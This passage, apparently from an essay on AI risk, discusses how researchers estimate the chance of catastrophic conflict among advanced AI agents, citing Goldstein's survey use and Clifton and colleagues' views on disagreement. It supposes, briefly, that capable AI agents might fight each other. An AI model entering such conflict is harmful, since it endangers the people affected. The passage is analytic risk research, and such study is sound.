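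These are personal judgements, and the race they describe could happen without any fighting between AIs. Goldstein cites a survey of AI researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction, but it covered every way advanced AI might lead to them. Clifton and colleagues expect people working on these questions to disagree mainly about how likely and how large such conflicts are, rather than whether they are possible. To estimate the risk from disagreement alone, researchers would need to know how often capable agents with the same aim still disagree after talking, and how often they then fight.
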